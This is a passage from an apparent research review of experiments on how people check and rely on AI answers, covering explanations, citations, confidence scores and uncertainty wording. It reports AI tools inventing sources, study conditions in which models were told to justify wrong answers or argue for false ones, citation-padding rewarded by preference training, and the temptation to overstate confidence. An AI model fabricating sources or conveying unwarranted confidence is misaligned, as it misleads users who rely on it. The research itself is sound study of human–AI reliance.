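More recent experiments have compared evidence that people can check with explanations that argue for an answer. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to judge whether details that an AI had extracted from articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place, were correct. About 70% were. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the AI's answer, and another had a short explanation written by a language model. The last two columns below are calculated from the paper's accuracy and acceptance rates.

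| What people had | Average time | Right judgements | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | 85.7% | 26% | 9% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 seconds | 83.1% | 19% | 16% |
| AI explanation | 25 seconds | 80.8% | 60% | 2% |

The paragraphs saved time without leading people to accept more wrong answers, much as Fok and Weld would expect. The explanations saved more time, but people who had them accepted more than twice as many wrong answers as people who had the article. How well people told right answers from wrong ones hardly differed, however, with d′, calculated from these averages, at about 2.0 for the article, 1.9 for the paragraphs and 1.8 for the explanations. The explanations therefore mainly made people more willing to accept answers, right or wrong.

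The test's design also put explanations at a disadvantage. The researchers told participants that the language model would check whether the answer was correct, but they had instructed it to justify every answer, including the wrong ones. A model instructed to assess the answers honestly might have done less harm.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, examined parts of an explanation separately. People judged whether AI-written sentences were accurate, with nine kinds of help from an AI fact-checker. The main comparison used the 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was least confident. When its verdict was right, people who saw only its search results and quoted evidence were right 79.3% of the time, versus 71.3% for people without help. When its verdict was wrong, they were right 64.0% of the time, no worse than the 61.5% for people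 without help.

Adding the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the verdict was right, but made people significantly less accurate than unaided people when it was wrong. This challenges the simple theory that explanations help whenever they let people check the answer, because the fuller display still included all the evidence in the plainer one. People apparently used that evidence less once they had a verdict to follow, so whether an explanation helps also depends on what accompanies the evidence.

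The plainer display did lead to complementary performance. Jain and colleagues let the AI decide the sentences it was confident about. Several people judged the rest with the help of the evidence, and the majority verdict counted. Overall accuracy was 91.3%, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone and 89.3% when the people had no help. But in a later round, after many participants had practised, the evidence no longer made a significant difference. Average unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, probably because participants had become better at finding such evidence themselves.

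One study found no clear benefit from showing users an AI's working, even in mathematics, which ought to be the ideal subject for checkable explanations. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) asked 19 students whether an AI's answers to competition problems were right. The students were correct 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the working. With about 150 judgements of each kind, the difference could easily be chance. The students were already good at the problems, so the working could add little.

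Zhu and colleagues also propose a verifiability score, which averages a reader's accuracy over four groups of answers. Right and wrong answers are each split by whether the reader could judge them correctly without the justification. A reader who accepts every answer gets 0.5, and one who judges every answer correctly gets 1. The researchers compared seven models, using other AI models as the readers, and found that the more accurate models tended to score lower, mostly because their wrong answers were harder to catch. Better models may write more convincing justifications for their mistakes. They also make their mistakes on harder questions, and the score only partly adjusts for difficulty.

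Requiring an AI to produce something checkable can also make it less accurate. *The Price of an Explanation* (2026) compares how an AI did on 120 tasks when it answered directly and when it had to write a program that produced the answer, so that a person could inspect the program. With the largest budget tested, the AI solved 93 tasks directly and 68 with programs.

*HoT* (2025) reports the result that is hardest to reconcile with the theory. It tests highlighted chain of thought, a method in which the AI repeats the question, marks its key facts, and marks the same facts in its answer so that a reader can match them. In a test with 63 students, the highlights cut the average time for judging an answer from 62 seconds to 47. Students recognised 84.5% of right answers with highlights and 78.8% without, but they caught only 54.8% of wrong answers with highlights, compared with 72.2% without.

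Most people would have predicted that these highlights make an answer easier to check. The highlights help with only part of the check, because they show where a fact came from but not whether the AI reasoned correctly from it. A defender of the theory can cite this limitation, which may be why the highlights misled people. Blanchard and colleagues distinguish features that make verification easier from features that make an answer look more authoritative or complete, and the highlights seem to have done some of both. But if researchers can reclassify an explanation as unverifiable after it has failed, no experiment can count against the theory.

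### What would refute the theory

Guo and colleagues, who judge explanations by how much they improve decisions, argue that the theory does not hold in general, because verifiability matches usefulness only when the explanation directly reveals the right answer. Other information can also help. For example, a warning that an AI is often wrong does not let users check a particular answer, but it may prompt experienced users to rely on knowledge the AI lacks. Guo and colleagues therefore separate what an explanation itself conveys about the right answer from what it helps people learn from the case.

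The experiment on fake hotel reviews does not settle the dispute. Highlighted words helped participants, although nobody can verify from a few words that a review is fake. But the participants still did worse than the AI alone, and Fok and Weld's claim is about complementary performance, in which a person and an AI together do better than either does alone.

Their claim is also hard to state precisely because they allow verification to be a matter of degree. Almost any useful hint could then count as partial verification, and the theory would amount to little more than the claim that helpful explanations help. To avoid this, researchers would have to measure verifiability before they knew the results. They could have one group of people only judge whether answers are right, with and without each explanation, and record how much faster or more accurate the explanation makes them. They could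 then use those figures to predict how well other people make decisions with the same AI.

The theory would be wrong if explanations that did not help people check the AI's answers still regularly led to complementary performance, where people and AI together outperform either alone, and the AI's answers without explanations did not. The comparison with unexplained answers is essential because Bansal and colleagues found complementary performance in their experiments even without explanations. The theory would also be in doubt if clearly checkable explanations failed to help people who had the knowledge and motivation to use them, on a task with room for improvement.

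### Verifiability and faithfulness

Fok and Weld rank verifiability above faithfulness in explanations of a single decision. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman has argued that people often reach an answer by intuition and work out the reasons afterwards. Such reasons are not faithful, because they don't describe how the person reached the answer, but a listener can safely accept the answer if the reasons hold up when checked. The full list of weights in a large formula is a faithful explanation, but no one could use it to check a particular result.

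Likewise, if the tenant's assistant cites clause 9 without having used it, the tenant can still read the clause, find the 60-day figure and send the letter. Whether the letter is correct doesn't depend on how the assistant arrived at the figure.

Faithfulness does affect what the tenant should expect next time. A tenant who believes the assistant read the clause may accept its next answer without checking the lease. If that lease requires 90 days, the assistant may say 60 again because that is common in other leases. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations can teach people over time what an AI can do. Faithfulness also matters whenever the user has no independent way to check the answer, since the explanation is then the only evidence for it.

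## Sources and quoted passages

AI tools usually let people check answers by citing sources. A tool may link to a web page, name a clause in a contract or quote a passage. A citation gives the user a chance to verify the answer but doesn't itself verify it, and several conditions must be met for the user's check to work.

### What a source has to do

Suppose the tenant asks how soon the landlord must return the deposit. The assistant answers 30 days and links to a page about deposits. The link helps the tenant check the answer only if all of these hold:

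1. The page exists.
2. It is relevant, so it covers deposits in the place where the tenant lives.
3. It supports the claim, so it gives 30 days as the limit for this kind of lease.
4. The tenant opens it.
5. The tenant understands it well enough to notice if the answer is wrong.

If users open the sources for only a quarter of answers, they can check no more than a quarter of the answers, even if every citation is flawless.

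A source that doesn't exist is the easiest failure to notice, because a reader who checks will find a dead link or no search results. A language model can produce a reference the same way it produces any other text, so a convincing title may not belong to a real work. Court cases invented by AI tools are the best-known example, and *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 case study in which ChatGPT made up medical sources.

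An irrelevant page takes slightly longer to reject, and a relevant page that does not support the claim is harder to catch. For example, a page about deposits might give 30 days for shops and 14 for homes. A tenant checking a claim that the figure for homes is 30 days could skim the page, see "30 days" and feel reassured.

Checking whether cited sources support an answer is also laborious. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) split each answer into claims and fetched the page cited for each one. A language model then judged whether the page supported the claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant to it. Because this was expensive, they ran it on only about 800 of their 24,000 conversations with AI search tools.

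The evidence on how often citations fail is mixed. According to Kim and colleagues, a 2023 evaluation of popular AI search engines by Liu, Zhang and Liang found that answers frequently contained inaccurate sources and unsupported statements. AI search has changed a great deal since then. When Kim and colleagues collected sources from the search engine Perplexity in the summer of 2024, all of them were real and relevant to the question, and they tended to be accurate. But the researchers used a dozen trivia questions and could not check every statement. A source can also be relevant to a question without supporting the particular sentence that cites it.

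Tracing an AI tool's answer back to its source shows only that the two match. A lease settles the tenant's notice period because the obligation comes from the lease, but a blog post about deposits may be wrong.

### What good sources add

Kim and colleagues first watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. In 11 cases, a participant reached the right answer even though ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and in seven of these the participant had checked sources. One question was how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled from each square to the next. ChatGPT got the size of the board wrong. The participant accepted its answer at first and corrected it after looking at the sources.

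The researchers then ran an experiment with 308 people and an invented assistant called Theta. Each participant answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Theta's answer was right or wrong, with or without an explanation, and with or without three links, and each participant saw all eight combinations once. The explanations were supporting details of the kind chatbots usually give, not accounts of how the system had worked.

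| What Theta gave | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Right answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The last column averages accuracy on the two kinds of question, since Theta was right exactly half the time.

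Explanations made people agree with Theta more often, whether it was right or wrong. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones. Calculated from these averages, d′, which measures how well people told right answers from wrong ones, is −0.33 for the answer alone, −0.17 with an explanation, 0.15 with sources and 0.10 with both.

The negative figures result from the choice of questions. Kim and colleagues kept only those that fewer than half the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, so the wrong answer usually sounded more plausible than the right one. This made participants likely to need help, but the results may not hold for subjects people know something about. Sources also did not make participants good at the task, on which guessing at random or accepting every answer Theta gave would have scored 50%.

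The sources were also good. Kim and colleagues suspect that junk sources or broken links would not help, and might cause harm by making an answer look more trustworthy.

Whether adding an explanation to the sources helps depends on how accurate the assistant is. Suppose the assistant were right 95% of the time and people behaved as they did in this study. They would answer about 71% of questions correctly with sources alone and 77% with both, because the explanation would mostly persuade them of true things. On the same assumption, sources alone would lead to more correct answers only if the assistant were right less than about 57% of the time. People might well behave differently with a better assistant, so the exact threshold means little.

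Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, which sometimes exposed the error. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil but gave Brazil's population as 213 million out of 430 million, or about half. People agreed with the wrong answer in 69.7% of cases when the explanation was inconsistent and in 83.3% when it was consistent.

Kim and colleagues suggest that software could detect and highlight such contradictions. But the finding rests on three questions, and the researchers did not assign the contradictions at random, so those questions may have differed in other ways. None of the explanations for right answers contradicted themselves, so the experiment can't show how often a contradiction would stop people from accepting a correct answer. A striking number of people still agreed, given that the explanations were short and needed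 no special knowledge.

### Why some people open sources and others don't

Participants opened at least one of Theta's sources in 28% of cases when there was no explanation and in 22 to 25% when there was one. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source and 45 did so every time they could. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which people checked even less often, though they only had to move the mouse over a number to see a web address. They did this for 9.8% of the answers that had citations.

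Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, found almost the opposite. Their 208 participants assessed eight claims that professional fact-checkers had examined, such as that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. For each claim, they saw an AI's verdict, its certainty as a percentage and two boxes that opened to show the documents behind the verdict. Some also saw an explanation. All participants then chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

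About 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three opened none. The closest comparable figures for Theta are the 15% who opened a source every time and the 61% who never did.

The most obvious reason is that opening a box takes less effort than following a link. The box opens beside the claim with one click and contains a text the researchers had already selected. A link leads to another site, where the user still has to find the relevant part. On the cost-benefit account of checking, this difference alone should have a large effect. About 83% of people without an explanation opened all the documents, compared with 55 to 57% of those who had one. So although the explanations told people what to look for by referring to particular passages, this can't be the main reason.

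Warren and colleagues also suggest that fact-checking may have seemed more serious than trivia. They are cautious about this explanation because people in an earlier study clicked only about 7% of links even when the questions were about health.

Other features of the experiment probably also encouraged participants to read the evidence. After each claim, they had to report which information they had used, and evidence was one of the options, so the question may have reminded them to look. The researchers had also removed the names of the sources, so Warren's participants could learn about the evidence only by reading it. Theta's links, by contrast, showed their addresses, and someone who sees that an answer cites the CIA's World Factbook may feel reassured without opening it.

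Participants accepted 73% of the AI's right verdicts and 36% of its wrong ones. The second figure is far lower than Theta's, but the two are hard to compare because participants could choose "do more research" without penalty and without committing to an answer. Unlike with Theta, explanations did not make people accept more wrong verdicts. Warren and colleagues think that access to the evidence kept people critical. That is plausible, but the experiment had no comparison group without the evidence.

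People who trusted the AI more reported using the evidence less (a modest correlation of −0.29). The correlation doesn't show whether trust led people to skip the evidence or reading the evidence lowered their trust. Pyae's survey of chatbot users had found no link between trusting answers and checking them.

### Whether people notice the error

When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open them. Most answers from those who opened a source were therefore still wrong, even though they spent about twice as long on the question (2.11 minutes against 1.08). Participants chose whether to open a source, so part of the difference may reflect who they were and how hard they tried.

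In their experiment with articles about threatened animals, Irons and colleagues excluded most cases in which someone had not opened the supporting material. The results therefore mainly concern what people did with the material after opening it.

People accepted 71.5% of the AI's answers when they had the full article, 64.7% with three paragraphs from it and 86.5% with a language model's explanation. Irons and colleagues treat 70% as the appropriate rate because about 70% of the answers were correct. By that standard, the article group was nearly perfect, the paragraph group slightly too suspicious and the explanation group much too trusting. But the acceptance rate doesn't show whether people accepted the correct answers. The paragraph group caught the most errors, while the explanation group missed more than half of them.

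The paragraphs may have done well partly because a search program chose them by how many important words they shared with the AI's answer. One article described a study in Scotland, but the AI's false answer placed it in Alberta, Canada. A search for words from that answer would find no paragraph about Alberta, which readers could take as a sign that something was wrong.

Irons and colleagues separated simple answers, such as where the study took place, from answers that required synthesis, such as its main finding or a list of threats to the animal. The kind of support made no significant difference to how accurately people judged simple answers. People judged synthesised answers more accurately with the full article than with the explanation. They also did somewhat better with the article than with the paragraphs, although this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

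Three paragraphs may not be enough to confirm a list of threats, because a reader has to find every threat in the text and one may be in a fourth paragraph. People given the paragraphs accepted fewer synthesised answers than people given the article, perhaps because they rejected what they could not confirm. People given the explanation accepted far more. The researchers made this comparison after the main analysis and had only three articles, so the result is tentative. Still, it suggests that a tool that quotes passages should also link to the whole document.

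Participants trusted the three kinds of support about equally (5.5 to 5.7 out of 7). But those who had the explanation rated their trust in the AI that had produced the answers at 5.4, compared with 4.1 for people with the article and 4.3 for people with the paragraphs, even though all three groups had judged answers of the same quality. The explanation seems to have increased people's trust in the AI, although it was supposed to help them check its answers.

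### Citations as signs of credibility

A citation can make users more likely to rely on an answer even if nobody opens it. Twenty-nine of Theta's users wrote that they had gone against its answer when it gave no sources, and one called missing links "a red flag". Judging an answer by whether it has citations is reasonable if tools cite sources mainly when they have good ones, but misleading if they add citations regardless.

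In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) tested how reference links affect trust, using a sample of 4,927 people representative of US adults. Participants read answers from Google's AI Overviews to nine search queries, on subjects such as gun control, vaccines and inflation, and rated their trust in each one. Some saw answers with reference links, either valid ones or ones that were broken, invalid or invented. Links raised both trust and willingness to share the answer with a friend, and the bad links raised them as much as the valid ones.

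The links did prompt some checking, since people who had them clicked more and spent longer on the answers, but evidently not enough to tell the good links from the bad. The increase in trust was larger among people without a college degree and people who had never worked in technology. It was statistically significant for only three of the nine queries taken separately, so the effect may vary a good deal by subject. The study measured trust rather than reliance, and the two often differ.

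In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, 303 people asked a chatbot ten questions of their own. The researchers took each answer from ChatGPT and added zero, one or five citations. For valid citations, they searched Google for pages that matched the finished answer, so the sources had played no part in producing it, although a reader would naturally assume they had. For random citations, they used pages from other participants' questions.

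Average trust was 7.73 out of 10 for answers without citations, 8.10 with one citation and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not significant. After adjusting for people's backgrounds, valid citations raised trust by 0.39 points. The gain was 0.27 points smaller with random citations, and the remaining gain of about 0.13 points may be due to chance. When people had looked at a random citation, they trusted the answer no more than an answer without citations (7.55 against 7.73).

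At face value, this is better news than Li and Aral's result, because people seem to have given random citations less credit, but it is hard to see how they could have known the citations were random. People looked at only about one citation in ten, so those who looked would have had to lower their ratings by nearly three points to bring the average down by 0.27, and they didn't lower them by anything close to that. The analysis also treated all 3,040 ratings as independent although each person gave about ten, which makes chance differences between groups look more reliable than they are. Li and Aral's much larger experiment deserves more weight.

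In the smaller study, however, people who had looked at a random citation did not trust the chatbot's next answers any less, which is discouraging.

Votes on real searches show a similar pattern. In 2025, Miroyan and colleagues set up a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous AI search tools and chose the better answer. In the roughly 12,000 votes they analysed, answers with more citations tended to win. In the conversations whose citations they checked, irrelevant citations were associated with winning almost as strongly as supporting ones, with statistical weights of 0.273 and 0.285. These are correlations, and answers with many irrelevant citations may have been better in other ways.

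Researchers judging answers in their own field seem harder to impress with citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons in which 102 researchers chose between two AI answers to scientific questions and could consult the cited works. After accounting for the answers' length and content, an increase of one standard deviation in the number of citations lowered an answer's chance of being chosen by 3.5 percentage points. The same increase in the variety of citations (citing different papers rather than repeating the same ones) raised it by 1.8 points. In a smaller set of 169 comparisons by people with PhDs, answers were less likely to be chosen when the citations in the text did not match the reference list.

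The effects are small, and the two studies differ in too many ways to show that expertise explains the contrast. The analysis by Hou and colleagues also can't show whether the researchers opened the works they could consult.

Developers train their models on such comparisons, so if the public rewards irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones, training on its votes may produce more citations without making them more accurate. Developers also use language models in place of human judges. Hou and colleagues tested four such models on the same scientific answers, without giving them access to the cited works. A typical increase in the variety of citations raised an answer's chance of winning by 5.2 to 7.5 percentage points, about three or four times as much as when researchers judged the answers.

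## Confidence signals, stated limits and experience

A citation gives the user something to check, whereas a label such as "80% confident" can only indicate how often the system is right on questions of that kind. In the rule for when a check is worthwhile, a good source makes checking quicker (c) or more effective (d), and a confidence score affects the user's estimate of the chance of an error (p). A tenant with 40 answers about a lease, each linked to the relevant clause, still has to decide which links to open.

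People can also estimate the chance of an error from what the maker discloses about the system's limits, or from their own experience with it.

### What makes a confidence score useful

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the system is correct. For example, 80% of the answers with a score of 80% should be correct. To measure miscalibration, researchers group a system's answers into bands by confidence and compare the average confidence in each band with the share of correct answers.

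expected calibration error = sum over all bands of (share of answers in the band × gap between average confidence and share right)

Calibration doesn't guarantee that a score is any help. Suppose three assistants each answer 100 questions and get 81 right.

| | Confidence shown | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 81% on all 100 answers | 0 | 0.50 |
| Assistant B | 95% on 60 answers (57 right), 60% on 40 answers (24 right) | 0 | 0.77 |
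| Assistant C | 55% on the 81 right answers, 50% on the 19 wrong ones | 0.46 | 1.00 |

AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means the scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones at all, and 1 means they separate them perfectly.

Assistant A is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't help users choose which answers to check. In the earlier example, a five-minute check was worthwhile if more than about 9% of outputs were wrong, so a user of Assistant A should check all 100 answers, while a user of Assistant B can skip the 60 with a score of 95%. Skipping them saves five hours and lets through about three more errors, each of which takes an hour to fix. Assistant C's percentages are badly off, but a user who worked out that its 55% answers are always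 right would never need to check anything.

Assistant B is fairly realistic. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured the confidence of three language models. On multiple-choice questions, confidence was the probability that the model gave to its chosen option. On trivia questions, it was the probability that the model gave to "true" when asked whether its own answer was true. The scores had an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78 for distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones. Chatbots don't normally display such scores, so most users have only the wording of an answer to go by.

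### Scores as numbers and labels

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) describes an early experiment in which 72 participants predicted whether people in a 1994 census earned more than $50,000 a year. For each of 40 cases, participants made their own prediction and then chose between it and an AI's. Half of the participants also saw a message that the model was correct "N times out of 10" on similar individuals. The researchers had confirmed that these figures were well calibrated.

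People who saw no confidence scores switched to the AI's prediction about equally often whatever its confidence. People who saw the scores switched more often when the AI's confidence was above 80%, even when they had to hand over the case before seeing the prediction. A chart of feature importance, shown to nine more people, had no such effect.

Yet the scores didn't make people's final predictions more accurate. Participants alone were right 65% of the time and the AI 75%, and both were less accurate on the same cases. When the AI's confidence was low, people's own predictions were no better than the AI's. When its confidence was high, people seldom disagreed with it, so they gained little by following it more. Bansal and colleagues found the same problem when they drew attention to doubtful answers. A low score is useful to someone who knows more than the AI about the case or can look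 the answer up, and Zhang's participants had neither advantage. Some had one extra fact, the person's marital status, but the AI was almost as accurate without it.

People also follow misplaced confidence. *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 184 people were given 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. They answered each puzzle, saw a simulated AI's answer labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their own. The AI was right on half the puzzles. Eight puzzles had fitting labels, with high confidence for a right answer or low confidence for a wrong one. Seven had misleading labels, which were the reverse, and five were labelled medium. People's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the puzzles with fitting labels and by two points on those with misleading ones.

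The labels that Fregosi and colleagues call "calibrated" separate right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, which calibration alone does not require. A well-calibrated system is still wrong on one in 20 of the answers it marks as 95% certain. The 20-point gain therefore suggests what an almost ideal signal could achieve, and real confidence scores would probably achieve less. All participants also saw the same puzzles in the same order, so the puzzles themselves may explain some of the difference.

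The misleading labels did harm mainly by making people reject good advice. The researchers calculated an index that equals 1 when people whose first answer was wrong reject the AI's right answer as often as they adopt it. The index was 0.54 when the AI's right answers carried a high-confidence label and 6.29 when they carried a low-confidence label.

Designers might be tempted to make a system sound surer than it is, but this makes wrong answers more persuasive, and people who discover the exaggeration may stop believing the scores. The temptation arises partly because exaggerated confidence can help. Vodrahalli and colleagues found in 2022 that it can make people who receive AI advice more accurate, since they tend to give good advice too little weight. Users might welcome it too. In the puzzle experiment, they rated advice with high confidence as more useful than advice with low confidence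 (2.48 against 1.87 out of 4). Whether the confidence was appropriate made much less difference to their ratings (2.21 against 2.09).

### Doubt in words

Small differences in how a chatbot words its doubt can have a large effect on whether people rely on its answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on answers introduced by different phrases.

| Phrase before the answer | People relied on it |
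|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I'm completely sure it's" | 92% |

The figures for "pretty sure" and "pretty confident" are 32 points apart, which few people would expect. Each figure seems to be based on about 25 judgements, so some of that gap may be chance. Even so, a developer who wants a phrase to convey a 70% chance of being right can't safely choose one by intuition.

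Whose doubt a sentence expresses also matters. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, tested expressions of uncertainty in an experiment with 404 people. According to the summary in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on the model when it was wrong, while the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." worked less well. Readers may take the impersonal version as a remark about what is known about the topic rather than about this answer.

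The default wording of a model's answer conveys little of the information in the model's own confidence scores. In the first experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, 122 people read questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. Their estimates distinguished right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance, with an AUC of 0.59 to 0.60. They also overestimated how often the multiple-choice answers were right.

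In a second experiment, 179 people saw answers that began "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". The answers came with a long explanation (typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), a short one (24 to 34 words) or none. Both the stated confidence and the length of the explanation strongly affected how much people believed the answers. They believed answers with long explanations most and answers with no explanation least. But they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones with long explanations (AUC 0.54) than with none (AUC 0.57).

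The researchers had varied the wording without regard to the model's confidence, so they could simulate an assistant whose wording matches its confidence by selecting the cases in which the model had expressed doubt when its score was low and certainty when it was high. In these cases, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, for much the same reason as in Zhang's experiment. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions.

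The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o. Newer models have long since replaced them, so the gap between scores and wording may be different now. The effect of length is more likely to last because it comes from how people read.

### Doubt about parts of an answer

Some parts of a long answer can be more certain than others, and showing users where the doubt lies may help them decide what to check. Villavicencio and colleagues tested this with 192 people who answered eight hard medical questions with help from a language model, which was right on four of them. All participants saw the same model answers. One group saw no information about uncertainty, and another saw a single percentage for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram of the reasoning with a percentage for each step, and a fourth saw the answer with doubtful words shaded red. Everyone could open links or search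 the web.

The shaded words made people agree with the model more often. The single percentage and the diagram did not, but they made people less confident in their own answers. People who saw the diagram also searched less and opened fewer links to check answers for themselves. None of the displays reliably made people more accurate.

The result for the diagram is the most worrying. It was supposed to show people which steps to check, but they seem to have treated it as a substitute for checking. The percentages weren't reliable enough for that, because they came from the model's own estimates, and models are often overconfident when they are wrong. The experiment can't show that the level of detail caused the differences, though, because the displays also differed in appearance and in how the researchers calculated the uncertainty. The researchers kept those differences because real systems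 would differ in the same ways.

### Stating the system's limits in advance

A maker can also explain a system's limits once, before anyone uses it. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* with a representative sample of 418 people from the United Kingdom and an AI that looks for melanoma in photographs of skin. For each of 15 photographs, participants saw a melanoma score, a score for the prediction's reliability, and a map of the areas that influenced the prediction. They rated their trust in the prediction and estimated its accuracy.

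Five groups received different introductions. One saw no examples, one saw examples of confident predictions, one saw examples of unconfident predictions, and one saw both. The fifth group also saw both, and learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could change the AI's prediction a lot, even though the skin was the same.

To assess calibration, the researchers compared people's ratings with six measures of the AI's actual performance. Examples made almost no difference, whether they were flattering or not. The demonstration of limits had an effect, mainly compared with the group that had seen no examples. This effect appeared only in the ratings of individual predictions, with three of the six measures for trust and four for estimated accuracy. A questionnaire about trust in the system as a whole showed no reliable effect once the analysis accounted for differences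 between people, such as their general readiness to trust AI.

The set of 15 photographs a person saw accounted for about 31% of the variation in how well their trust in the predictions was calibrated, while the introduction accounted for about 3%. Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people see matter more than what they hear in advance. But much of this difference may arise because the AI did better on some sets than on others, so the distance between trust and performance would vary even if everyone gave the same rating. The sets accounted for only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves.

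Participants' calibration did not visibly improve over the 15 photographs, but the statistical models meant to test this directly gave no reliable results. Improvement would have been surprising, because participants never found out which photographs showed a melanoma.

### Learning from right and wrong answers

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on what people can learn when they find out whether an AI was right. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence. They got about half right. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI that had been told to argue for a particular answer, whether or not it was correct.

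In the first four conversations, a "helpful" AI argued for the right answer every time, an "unhelpful" one argued for the wrong answer every time, and a "mixed" one argued for the right answer twice. The AI agreed with the participant's own answer in two of these conversations and disagreed in the other two, so participants could not judge it by how often it agreed with them. In the fifth conversation, the AI disagreed with every participant, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched to its answer.

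| Experiment | Question in the last conversation | Correct answers shown | Helpful | Mixed | Unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One the participant was unsure about | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | One the participant was unsure about | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | The participant's most confident right answer | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | The participant's most confident right answer | No | 38% | – | 48% |
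| 4 | One the participant was confident about | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |

The third experiment is the most informative because the researchers randomly assigned who would see the correct answer after each conversation. In the last conversation, participants had the right answer and were 95% confident on average. The AI argued for the wrong answer, regardless of what it had done before. Anyone who followed it gave up a right answer, so all four figures are rates of overreliance.

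When people saw the correct answers, they learned how accurate their AI was. Of the people whose AI had been wrong four times, 21% followed its next answer, which is not reliably more than would have switched by chance. When the AI had been right four times, 67% followed its next answer, which was wrong. Deferring to an adviser with a perfect record was still a reasonable strategy, because 45% of the answers that participants in these experiments had given with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

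When people did not see the correct answers, 38% followed the helpful AI and 48% followed the unhelpful one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Those with the unhelpful AI had just argued with it about four questions in a row on which they felt sure of themselves. It was wrong every time, but this had no detectable effect on whether they followed it next.

Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI starts high and that people lose it rather than gain it. The high start is clear from the fourth experiment, in which 83% of people switched to the AI's answer the first time it disagreed with them. But the third experiment suggests that people can also gain trust. Seeing the correct answers lowered the switching rate by 27 points for the unhelpful AI and raised it by 29 points for the helpful one. In the first two experiments, people were unsure of their own answers and nearly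 all of them followed the AI, which left little room for an increase.

In the third experiment, some participants got a one-line hint with the AI's answer instead of a conversation. Among those who saw the correct answers, 25% followed a helpful source of hints and 6% followed an unhelpful one. The AI's arguments therefore made people much more willing to follow it, but people could learn whether it was helpful even without arguments.

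Conversation helped people in one way, by making them more likely to accept the AI's answer when it was right than when it was wrong. In the early conversations of the third experiment, participants who never saw the correct answers switched to the AI's answer 81% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. Bare hints produced no such gap. Across all four experiments, the gap was about 17 points for people who were 90% confident in their own answer and almost zero for people who were 50% confident. So people who feel sure of an answer can often resist a false argument, but they don't seem to trust the AI less for having made it.

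People may follow an AI's advice even when they recognise that it is unreliable. In the first experiment, participants rated the unhelpful AI's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% adopted its last answer. About 40% would have switched by chance, given how little confidence they had in their own answers. Self-reported knowledge of the subject did not protect people, but those who enjoy mental effort were somewhat harder to persuade.

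The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, who had the same instructions. A perfect record made the AI far more persuasive than a mixed record did (90% against 55%), but hardly helped the humans (51% against 45%). The human advisers often had to defend answers they didn't understand, and their explanations may have kept them from getting credit for being right.

Unlike the AI in these experiments, ordinary assistants aren't wrong every time, and their makers don't tell them to argue for false answers. Participants had no money at stake, and five short conversations are a poor substitute for months of use. The finding that people didn't learn without seeing the answers comes only from students at one university. Still, an AI that is always wrong should be the easiest kind to detect, and users have far fewer errors to notice when an assistant is wrong one time in 20.

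### Recovering from confident errors

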